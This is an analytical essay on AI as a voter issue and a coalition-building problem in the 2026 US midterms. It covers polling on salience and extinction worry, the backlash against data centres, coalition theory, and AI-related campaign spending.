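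Lovely's argument depends on the cause being popular, as regulating AI is, and on people caring about it. The examples are well chosen but few, and easier cases than AI. Voters could see the effect of tariffs in prices, and Minneapolis was on the news every night. They would see no comparable harm from a decision not to regulate AI until something went badly wrong. Climate policy fits the argument poorly, since Republican leaders have often kept opposing measures to cut emissions even when those measures polled well.

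The Biden and Trump examples also concern what presidents did, whereas the fear that AI will divide voters by party, as climate change did, is mainly about what voters come to believe. Both sides could be right, because Democratic attacks might force Trump into a concession on AI in 2027 while also leading Republican voters to see worrying about AI as something Democrats do. The replies to Sanders about Flock cameras are the only example that concerns ordinary conservatives, and nobody counted how many others came to like the cameras more because Sanders disliked them.

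Another round of Annenberg's panel would be a better test. Annenberg interviewed 515 Republicans in June and July, two months before Trump's posts. Asking the same people the same questions again would show how many had changed their minds, and whether those who follow politics most closely had changed the most.

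## When worry about AI affects votes

The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to Jain, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2%, or some 60 people, were in both groups.

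These figures imply that about 7% of the voters who expected extinction had AI in their top two issues, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The Argument rounded its percentages, so the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, about nine in ten people who thought AI would probably kill everyone had two issues they cared about more.

Another poll from the same month gave a similar result. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of 1,012 likely voters chose AI from a list as the biggest issue facing the country, and 4% put it first or second.

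### Why people who expect extinction vote on other things

Some of the 27% probably made up their answer on the spot, so it would not affect their priorities. But people can also rank a danger low when they are sure it is real.

Someone who expects AI to end humanity one day may still vote on this winter's heating bill, because extinction seems far off. Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the poll, argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives. The poll gives this some support, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far.

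Jain compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular but gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans. Yank-Jacobs worries that voters also won't care about AI until there is a crisis. Extinction can't change their minds, so the crisis would have to be a smaller disaster.

People may also feel that voting can't help. In focus groups held by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risks, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. If people see a layoff as a private problem, they may well see extinction as something no congressional candidate can prevent. None of these polls asked whether voters thought anything could be done, so we can't tell how common this feeling is.

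Finally, voters may not see a difference between the candidates. El País' *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos* includes an analysis by Nate Cohn of a New York Times/Siena poll from September 2026. In the poll, 42% of voters said the Republicans would handle AI and data centres better and 40% said the Democrats would. Only 82% had a preference, compared with 97% on immigration, and Cohn jokes that 80% of Americans would pick a party even on a question that had nothing to do with politics.

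A simple model separates how much voters care from how much they think the candidates differ. Suppose Denise, the pharmacy manager in Michigan, compares a Democrat and a Republican by adding up

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

where each *w* is the weight she gives an issue (its salience) and each *d* is how much better she thinks the Democrat is on it. If the total is positive, she votes for the Democrat. Say that prices have a weight of 10 and she thinks the Republican is slightly better on them (*d* = −1), while AI has a weight of 2 and she thinks the Democrat is much better (*d* = 3). The total is −10 + 6 = −4, so she votes for the Republican, even though she agrees with the Democrat about AI. If AI's weight rose from 2 to 4, her vote would change. But if both candidates promised "guardrails" and she could not tell their plans apart, *d* would be zero and AI would not affect her vote however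 much she cared about it.

Understanding the arguments could therefore affect votes even if it doesn't make AI a more salient issue. A voter who can tell a serious safety law from a symbolic one will see differences between candidates that Denise does not.

### How salience changes what politicians do

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the Seismic study (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), draws on political research to explain why voters' agreement alone moves few politicians. When the public gives an issue little weight, lobbyists, officials and party leaders mostly decide the outcome. If Denise votes based on grocery prices, a senator can ignore her view on AI without losing her vote.

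Data centres are the clearest case of a politician changing position on an AI-related issue because it became salient. According to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), 65% of voters supported building them across the country in March 2025 and 14% opposed it. By April 2026, about 36% supported it and 53% opposed it.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some permits, and that the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent, said the pause was "in name only" and won the governorship in November. The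 issue's prominence among voters made Abbott change course within about a year, but it did not ensure that he carried out the new policy well or that voters believed in it.

### A test of eighteen messages

Campaigners who want to raise the salience of AI need to know which messages work. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

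The method, called best-worst choice or MaxDiff, avoids a common problem with ratings, which is that people give high marks to nearly everything. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling. If Denise sees A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, her two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C unknown. Across the whole survey, each message appeared about 3,500 times. In its simplest form, a message's score is

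(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied the least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, though one unpopular message about an AI therapist accounted for much of the low score for mental health. Messages about existential risk scored lowest.

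According to the study's abstract, existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more with things that relate to their own lives. They also judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI.

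The first explanation fits the results poorly. In focus groups, people repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. These are grim reminders of death, yet messages about children did well. Familiarity is a better explanation, since parents can easily imagine their own child in trouble and most adults know what losing a job would mean.

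People also have fairly specific views about AI and jobs. Social Europe (2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries in which support for strict regulation of AI at work was highest when firms made no extra profit from layoffs and lowest when new jobs appeared alongside the job losses.

Best-worst choice only ranks messages against each other. Each question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores average about zero however persuasive the 18 messages are. A message that raised concern by ten points would come last if the other 17 raised it by eleven. The study did not compare people's concern before and after reading, and nobody signed a petition or called a representative as part of it. In the focus groups, people who worried about their jobs seldom thought of political action, which is a reason to doubt the winning theme. The study also tested only three messages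 about extinction, a small sample of what someone could say about it.

The study was meant to help campaigns mobilise the public, and it recommends a strategy that Seismic favoured. But its authors accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that people disliked hearing about that risk.

### Whether 2026 fits the prediction

Trippenbach and colleagues predicted that a popular movement focused specifically on catastrophic risk would be hard to build and might backfire. They thought everyday harms could make AI a political priority, and that the resulting laws, such as mandatory testing before release, might also reduce catastrophic risks.

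The opposition to data centres fits the study's prediction that a nearby, concrete harm would raise salience. People can see a data centre, hear it and blame it for their electricity bill, and it mobilised them faster than anything else about AI. But the study did not anticipate this particular harm, as none of the six themes it tested concerned data centres or energy prices.

September's events fit less well. Earlier warnings about extinction had done little to raise public interest in regulating AI, at least by the study's rough measure of Google searches. Jacob Coxon's warning was also about extinction, but it drew an enormous audience. Cohn wrote that AI safety had become a major political issue in the ten days after the Times finalised its questionnaire. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that on election night Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, spoke of tech titans who "build bunkers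 while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction".

The message test did not rule this out, because it tested short, anonymous messages, not an insider resigning after a series of real incidents. The attention may not have affected people's votes. Ossoff's line also includes an everyday grievance, since the bunkers belong to billionaires.

### From under 1% to 56%

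Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered in the midterms of 3 November 2026. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" one, which together make up the widely quoted 56%. A Blaze Media column (2026) replied that AI and data centres had ranked "a distant 19th" among issues in a New York Times/Siena survey. It credited the observation to Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy official who founded the tech-friendly group Chamber of Progress.

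The ranking appears to come from the survey that Cohn analysed, in which 11 of 1,503 likely voters (0.7%) named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. Sampling error alone could have made that number anything from about 5 to 18. The share is more informative than the rank, because so many other issues also have around 1% that a few answers either way can move an issue several places. The poll ran from 8 to 13 September, starting on the day Coxon resigned and ending seven weeks before the election.

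Other polls fall between these two. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll in which 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% said AI was very important to their vote. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the roughly 100,000 midterm voters in an Associated Press poll called AI crucial.

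| Poll | Date in 2026 | What voters did | Subject | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | 8–13 September | Named the most important issue for their vote | AI or data centres | 0.7% |
| Echelon Insights | 11–14 June | Chose the country's biggest issue | AI | 1% |
| NBC News | October | Gave the country's most important issue | AI data centres | 3% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Gave their top two issues | AI | 6% |
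| AP Voter Poll | November | Rated AI as a factor in their vote | AI | About 25% "crucial" |
| Pew Research Center | Released 8 October | Rated each of 16 issues | AI | 44% "very important" |
| NBC News exit poll | November | Rated a factor in their vote | Data centres, possibly with AI | 56% "crucial" or "major" |

The low figures all come from questions that limited people to one or two issues, while the high ones come from questions that let people call as many issues important as they liked. In Pew's poll, the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important (the percentages add up to 823%), and AI came 11th, just behind gun policy. In the AP poll, about nine in ten voters called the cost of living crucial or major, so 56% is not as high as it seems.

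Whether a question names AI also matters, because some people call AI important when asked about it but would not have raised it themselves. Denise could truthfully tell the Times that her most important issue was the cost of living, tell Pew that AI was very important, and tell NBC that data centres were a major factor.

News reports also disagree about what NBC's exit poll asked. Reason describes the question as about data centres, as do Nazzaro and Frazin, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it as about "AI and data centers". Either way, the 56% includes people whose only complaint was their electricity bill.

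Open-ended questions can also understate an issue's importance. Reason argues that voters object to data centres mainly because the centres could raise electricity prices, so some of the many voters who named the cost of living may also be angry about data centres.

Quinnipiac's poll from late September has the opposite problem. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reported that nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI. In the model of Denise's vote, this question treats the candidates as differing only on AI, so it shows in which direction AI would affect her vote but not how strongly.

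Voters can also call an issue a factor in their vote without changing their vote because of it. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A lifelong Democrat could likewise have called data centres crucial and still voted Democratic as usual.

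Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centres helped Democrats. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report that in August, Americans who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. But general anger at Trump, who supported data centres, could have caused both their opposition and their voting plans.

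However, Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, which left voters little difference between the candidates on the issue. In the model, *w* was high but *d* was near zero. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult states, who would have had smaller margins whatever they advertised, were more willing to try the issue.

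Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in an election dominated by prices. Gage (2026) warns in *The AI factions* that the effect of AI-related spending is hard to separate from that wave, and the same is true of AI as an issue. AI probably mattered to many voters as one grievance among several and may have decided some close races. No poll cited here shows that fear of extinction changed many votes.

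### Forty of forty-one local measures

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and went against the industry in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Some measures banned data centres or paused their construction, while others limited energy use or required voters to approve each project. Some were only advisory. Talking Points Memo's *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers* reports that a 180-day pause in Oxford County, Maine, passed by 76% to 24% and that an advisory measure in Morgan, Illinois, won 88%.

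Other counts differ slightly because some results came in late and trackers included different measures. Reason counted two losses, and the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union found that 44 of 47 measures passed. One measure in Kansas was actually a ban on a type of battery storage.

Many of these votes changed local rules, but few people voted in them. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) cites More Perfect Union's tally of 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restriction. Recent national midterms have each drawn more than 100 million voters. The places that held these votes were probably also unusually hostile to data centres, since a measure seldom reaches the ballot unless somebody local is angry enough to put it there.

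Salience also matters much less for a ballot measure. Voters who came to the polls for other reasons can answer the question without giving up anything on prices or immigration. Wide but mild support, which a member of Congress can safely ignore, is enough to win. Getting the measure onto the ballot is harder, but it takes only a small group of people who care a lot.

### What opponents of data centres object to

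A vote against a data centre is weak evidence that someone fears losing control of AI. Two surveys in the months before the election asked opponents of data centres to explain their opposition in their own words. The August figures below come from the survey researchers in Talking Points Memo. The September figures are the Times/Siena results, as reported in TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

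| Reason for opposition | August survey | Times/Siena, September |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, including water | 28% | 32% |
| Local community or quality of life | 15% | 21% |
| General distrust of AI | 13% | 18% |
| Utility bills | 10% | Not listed |
| Concerns about AI regulation | Not listed | 10% |
| Local economy and jobs | Not listed | 9% |

In the Times/Siena poll, 28% of opponents mentioned distrust of AI or its regulation, but most of them probably didn't have loss of control specifically in mind. Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) reports that one cited *The Terminator* and another found AI terrifying. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give distrust of AI as their reason, while Democrats mentioned the environment almost twice as often.

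Change Research tested the connection with AI more directly in April 2026. It described data centres to some voters as supporting technologies such as AI, and to others as places that store and process data. Opposition was 55% with AI in the question and 51% without it. This suggests that AI itself added little to the opposition, although many people in the second group may have thought of AI anyway after a year of news about data centres.

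Views of AI are still somewhat connected to views of data centres. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. But opposition can grow without any change in views of AI, as it did in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys that spring and summer.

Some invented figures show how little a single vote reveals. Suppose a third of voters fear loss of control, and 85% of them oppose a local data centre, compared with 70% of everyone else. Total opposition is then 75%, close to the 76% in NBC's exit poll. Among the opponents, the share who fear loss of control is

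(0.333 × 0.85) / 0.75 ≈ 38%

Learning that Denise voted against a data centre would therefore raise the chance that she fears loss of control from 33% to 38%. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs" and for voters' fears of being replaced by AI, losing their livelihoods and paying more for energy, but he did not list extinction.

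## How groups with different reasons back the same policy

A voter who opposes a data centre because of its water use can help someone who fears human extinction from AI, if both want the same law. Such a coalition might hold together because its members agree on a measure, share certain beliefs, or use the same word to mean different things. How long it is likely to last depends on which of these reasons applies.

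### Agreeing on a measure

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement *incompletely theorized* when people accept the same result without agreeing on the deepest reasons for it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he gives the example of protecting endangered species. Three people can back the same law even if one believes that people have duties to nature, another that rare species keep ecosystems stable, and a third that an obscure plant may contain a medicine.

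Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people disagree about an abstraction, they can move to something more particular. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission could not agree on a theory of punishment, so they based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had already been giving.

Sunstein expects agreements between people with different reasons to be fairly stable, because the losing side will "lose a decision, but not the world". Nobody has told them that their deepest convictions are wrong, and they may win next time. Sunstein also points out that people can know something is true without knowing why. Denise cannot explain how AI could kill everyone, but by this standard that does not make her a worse coalition partner if she backs the right bill.

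But Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who decide one case at a time, and agreeing on one measure may not help people agree on the next. If the three supporters could afford to save only a majestic bird or a dull plant with medical promise, their reasons would affect which one they chose. Legislators working on AI would face choices like this often, because the technology keeps changing.

People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. Sunstein notes that legislators have often been able to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to work out what that meant. Agreement that AI needs "guardrails" similarly leaves open what those guardrails should be.

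### Sharing beliefs

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the *advocacy coalition framework* in the 1980s to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more. Sabatier (2007), in a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* written with Christopher Weible, sorts beliefs into three layers:

- Deep core beliefs are general values, such as the relative importance of liberty and equality.
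- Policy core beliefs apply to a whole policy area. They include how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts and how much governments should do.
- Secondary beliefs are about details, such as a programme's budget or the rules for one locality.

According to the advocacy coalition framework, people look for allies who share their policy core beliefs, but they can bargain over secondary ones. Coalitions built this way should last because people seldom change their core beliefs. Hostility towards opponents also helps hold them together. People remember defeats better than victories and come to see their opponents as more powerful and malicious than they are, which Sabatier calls the "devil shift". This makes allies more valuable to them. Coalitions can survive some internal differences. In California, recreational and commercial fishers both opposed marine protected areas,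 although they disagreed about the causes of the problem and formed separate camps within the opposition.

AI policy may be too new for this to apply. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) identifies new policy areas by three signs: a new problem, few existing policies and no clear answer about which level of government should act. American AI policy largely fits this description, especially because one of its main disputes is whether states may regulate AI.

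Ingold and colleagues used surveys of 106 organisations in Switzerland, including parties, agencies, companies and campaign groups, about fracking, food waste and antibiotic resistance. Shared core beliefs poorly predicted which organisations wanted the same policies. On fracking, only six of 22 organisations stood out for prioritising the environment, but 18 favoured restrictions. Organisations also worked with those they disagreed with. In the antibiotics case, the five organisations that opposed market regulation reported 24% of the possible working links with the other, larger camp, whose members reported only 16% of the possible links with one another.

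Political scientists use the term "coalitions of convenience" for groups that back the same policy for different reasons. The Swiss study's samples were small, and Swiss politics puts unusual weight on consensus, so American groups may form coalitions around shared beliefs sooner. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that everyone who now campaigns against AI companies shares the same core beliefs.

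### Sharing a word

Between 2008 and 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Critch asked dozens of people what they meant by "consciousness". *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023) lists 17 different answers from about thirty conversations. Some people meant the ability to examine their own thoughts, others the feeling of being awake, and others the sense of where their limbs are. Nearly all thought consciousness was valuable, and more than 80% of the time they seemed surprised to hear what others meant by it.

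Critch calls a group united by a word that its members define differently a *conflationary alliance*. The confusion makes the group larger, because each precise meaning would attract fewer supporters. Critch predicts that the alliance will last as long as its members avoid clarifying the word, whether deliberately or out of habit, and that a clear definition would split it into factions.

The evidence for this is weak. Critch reports the conversations from memory and gives no example of an alliance that broke up because someone defined its key word. Critch also suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may be confused terms in AI debates, but doesn't argue for this. "Human control" could be another, since patients and safety researchers may both want it but mean different things by it.

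Campaigners can use such a word for years without defining it, but legislators have to specify what it covers when they draft a law. If Critch is right, the coalition is in danger once that drafting begins.

### Four groups and four bills

Suppose four groups want Congress to act on AI, and each can deliver the votes of some senators whom no other group can reach. Safety advocates have 12 votes, child-safety groups 20, opponents of data centres 16 and unions 15. They consider four bills:

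- The licence bill requires federal approval before a company trains a system more capable than today's.
- The retraining bill helps workers who lose their jobs to AI, and pays for this with a tax on new data centres.
- The data centre bill halts construction of large data centres for two years.
- The chatbot bill requires age checks and makes companies liable when their chatbots harm children.

Safety advocates accept all four bills. Child-safety groups reject the licence bill because companies could tell a court that the government had approved their product. Opponents of data centres reject the retraining bill because its tax would give politicians a reason to want more data centres. Unions reject the data centre bill because their members build data centres.

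| Bill | Safety advocates (12) | Child-safety groups (20) | Data centre opponents (16) | Unions (15) | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 43 |
| Retraining | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 47 |
| Data centre | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 48 |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 63 |

If *Aᵢ* is the set of bills that group *i* accepts, the bills that everyone accepts are

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

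Adding a group to the coalition can shrink the set of bills that all its members accept, but can never enlarge it. If the groups join in the order of the table, the coalition grows from 12 votes to 32, 48 and 63, while the number of bills in the set falls from four to three, two and one. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and the only bill that the 63-vote coalition agrees on is the chatbot bill, which does nothing about loss of control. The safety advocates who started the coalition have had to give up the licence bill.

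An opponent can also break up this coalition without changing anyone's mind. If the AI companies offer to support the chatbot bill in return for the child-safety groups' help in defeating everything else, those groups get all they asked for, and the other three are left with 43 votes.

Blocking most bills takes 41 votes, so those 43 are still enough. The coalition can block bills after losing any one of its four groups, but it needs all four to pass a law. So a coalition that is good at blocking bills may be unable to pass them, even if its members are equally committed to both.

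These numbers are invented, and real groups can redraft their proposals. A clause protecting parents' right to sue might win over the child-safety groups, and general taxes could pay for the retraining. The groups could also combine everything into one package in which each accepts something it dislikes. In the advocacy coalition framework's terms, such compromises work if the objections are secondary beliefs. The negotiators, though no one else, must also understand the AI risk claim well enough to know which parts of the licence bill would reduce the danger and which they could safely give away.

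### The 99 to 1 vote

Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew summary of a Politico investigation, traces the fight over state AI regulation to May 2025, when technology companies used their influence with the Trump administration to promote a clause in the budget bill. The clause would have barred states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. Its opponents only had to keep it from becoming law, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

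The moratorium's critics had little in common. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) quotes Democratic Senator Chris Murphy saying that people wanted AI but also protection from abuse. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, defended the right of states to make laws "on AI and anything else". Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies spoke for religious Americans, workers and child-safety campaigners.

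Removing the clause suited all of them because it left each state free to choose. California could regulate the largest AI developers, Tennessee could protect singers from voice clones, and other states could pass no AI laws at all. The senators had reached the kind of agreement Sunstein describes, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. This one was unusually easy to reach because they did not have to define AI, create an agency or decide what any state should do.

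The margin also makes the opposition look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

The failure of a compromise a few days before the vote is a better sign of the coalition's strength. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. This was an attempt to satisfy two of the groups and leave out the rest. But child-safety advocates thought the exemptions too weak, and Blackburn withdrew her support. The groups may, however, have rejected the compromise because it was a poor offer, not out of loyalty to one another.

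Weigel reported that by November the defeated proposal for a ban was back and Republicans were openly split over it. The industry's campaign group had begun running advertisements calling for national standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property while letting American companies win. Each of these protections would appeal to a different part of the coalition.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

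On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people at the Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom. The Future of Life Institute had organised the assembly around 33 principles, including that humans must remain in charge and that companies should be accountable for the effects of their technology. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes an audience that included actors, clergy and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

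Sanders warned that AI could escape human control and promised a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. Bannon told the audience, "We're not doomers," but said the industry's leaders had lost the public's trust. Both attacked the power of technology billionaires.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed most sharply about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. Bannon also called for removing all Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

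These positions are compatible in principle. During the Cold War, the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting what companies could sell to it. But China might well refuse to pause under an embargo, and a senator who wants the embargo first might never pursue the pause. If Congress took up either man's China policy, the other would probably oppose it.

Critch's theory doesn't fit this alliance well, because anyone who listened to both speeches would have known that the two men wanted different things. They agreed on a principle but openly disagreed about what it required. That kind of agreement is easier to sustain in speeches than in a committee writing a bill.

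Sanders and some people on the right may share some policy core beliefs, such as that a few companies have gained dangerous power. Others on the right share his diagnosis but not his view of government. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative columnist shares Sanders's fears about jobs, privacy and technology billionaires, but is reluctant to call for new regulation and expects to differ from him on solutions. The framework would treat this as a serious gap, because it counts the role of government as a policy core belief.

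Republican leaders offered a concession to one part of the coalition that same week. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI, arguing that China would catch up, but the House planned to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to shield people from the energy costs of data centres. Such a law could please voters angry about their electricity bills without restricting what companies build. But it might not have drawn many opponents of data centres away from the coalition, since few of them gave utility bills as their reason.

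### Why the spending totals differ

Gage counts six factions in AI politics, three of which spent real money on the midterms:

- The Tech Right believes that AI will bring abundance and wants one light federal law to override the states. Its main network of super PACs is Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
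- The AI Safety faction believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for the leading developers. It works with both parties through the Public First network, to which Anthropic gave $40 million.
- The AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund their two groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together.

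Campaign finance trackers often group Guardrails Alliance and Public First together as "pro-safety", but the two could easily come into conflict. Guardrails Alliance wants to make taking AI money a political liability and has said it will oppose candidates the industry backs, while Public First gets about half its money from an AI company.

Reports of the two sides' spending differ so much that a reader could believe either side had the larger war chest:

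| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Industry side | Regulation side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | June | Spending so far by both main networks | Over $37 million combined | Included in the combined figure |
| Scripps News | September | Money raised by the main networks | $125 million | $80 million |
| HR NEWS | October | Both main networks' spending on primaries | $50.7 million combined | Included in the combined figure |
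| NDTV Profit | November | Spending by the main networks | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Gage | 6 November | Federal independent expenditures | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

The industry raised more money than its opponents but spent less. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) counted donations to each network. Leading the Future ended the election with more than $20 million unspent.

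The lowest totals come from Gage, who counts only independent expenditures, which are spending on advertisements and other messages that urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate. Groups must report these to the Federal Election Commission. The category leaves out spending on staff, donations to other committees and races for state office, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. It also leaves out general advertisements about AI policy, which Leading the Future's nonprofit arm can run without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

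The sources' totals also cover different groups. Gage's $44.4 million includes the populists as well as Public First, whereas NDTV Profit gives Public First's own figure for its spending alone. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives larger sums, $116 million for Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million for Brockman and his wife, because it counts all their political giving.

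Reported spending totals can differ even for a single race. Leading the Future and an allied committee supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that she received over $2 million from one committee. Gage found $3.2 million in federal records, NDTV Profit reported more than $4.1 million, and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* counted $4.8 million from two committees. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

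### Alex Bores and the primaries

Both main networks concentrated their spending on primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited by HR NEWS. Primaries have fewer voters and less publicity, so the same money has more effect.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The attack seemed to help him at first. When Weigel wrote about the race in November 2025, Bores was far from the front of a crowded field and enjoying the attention. The network later spent $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million for him, and Ynet puts the total spent for him by all supporters of regulation at $19 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

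The industry had defeated the candidate it most wanted to defeat, spending less than half as much as his supporters. But a candidate who starts well behind usually loses anyway, and nobody has shown that the advertisements decided the race. According to NDTV Profit, the win also mobilised safety advocates and angered OpenAI's staff, and Brockman then backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

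Few of the advertisements on either side were about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that quoted Trump's praise of the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and another that praised the Oregon Democrat Val Hoyle for standing up to drug companies. A candidate who wins with the help of such advertisements may feel grateful to the donors but has no reason to think that voters want an AI law.

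### Who won in November

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. The industry group's success rate was higher mostly because it chose safe seats. Gage reports that it lost all three competitive general elections it entered, where it backed Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina.

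Public First's results split by party. Four Democrats whom Gage lists won: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Of the five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer lost in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Leading the Future had supported Singer's opponent, Jared Moskowitz, in the Democratic primary.

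The Democratic wave would probably have produced a similar pattern even if the money had made no difference. Predicting that Democrats would win and Republicans would lose gets 12 of these 13 candidates right, counting Moskowitz, while predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose gets eight. The sample is small, and Gage chose these races because they were notable, but the results suggest that party mattered much more than either side's position on AI.

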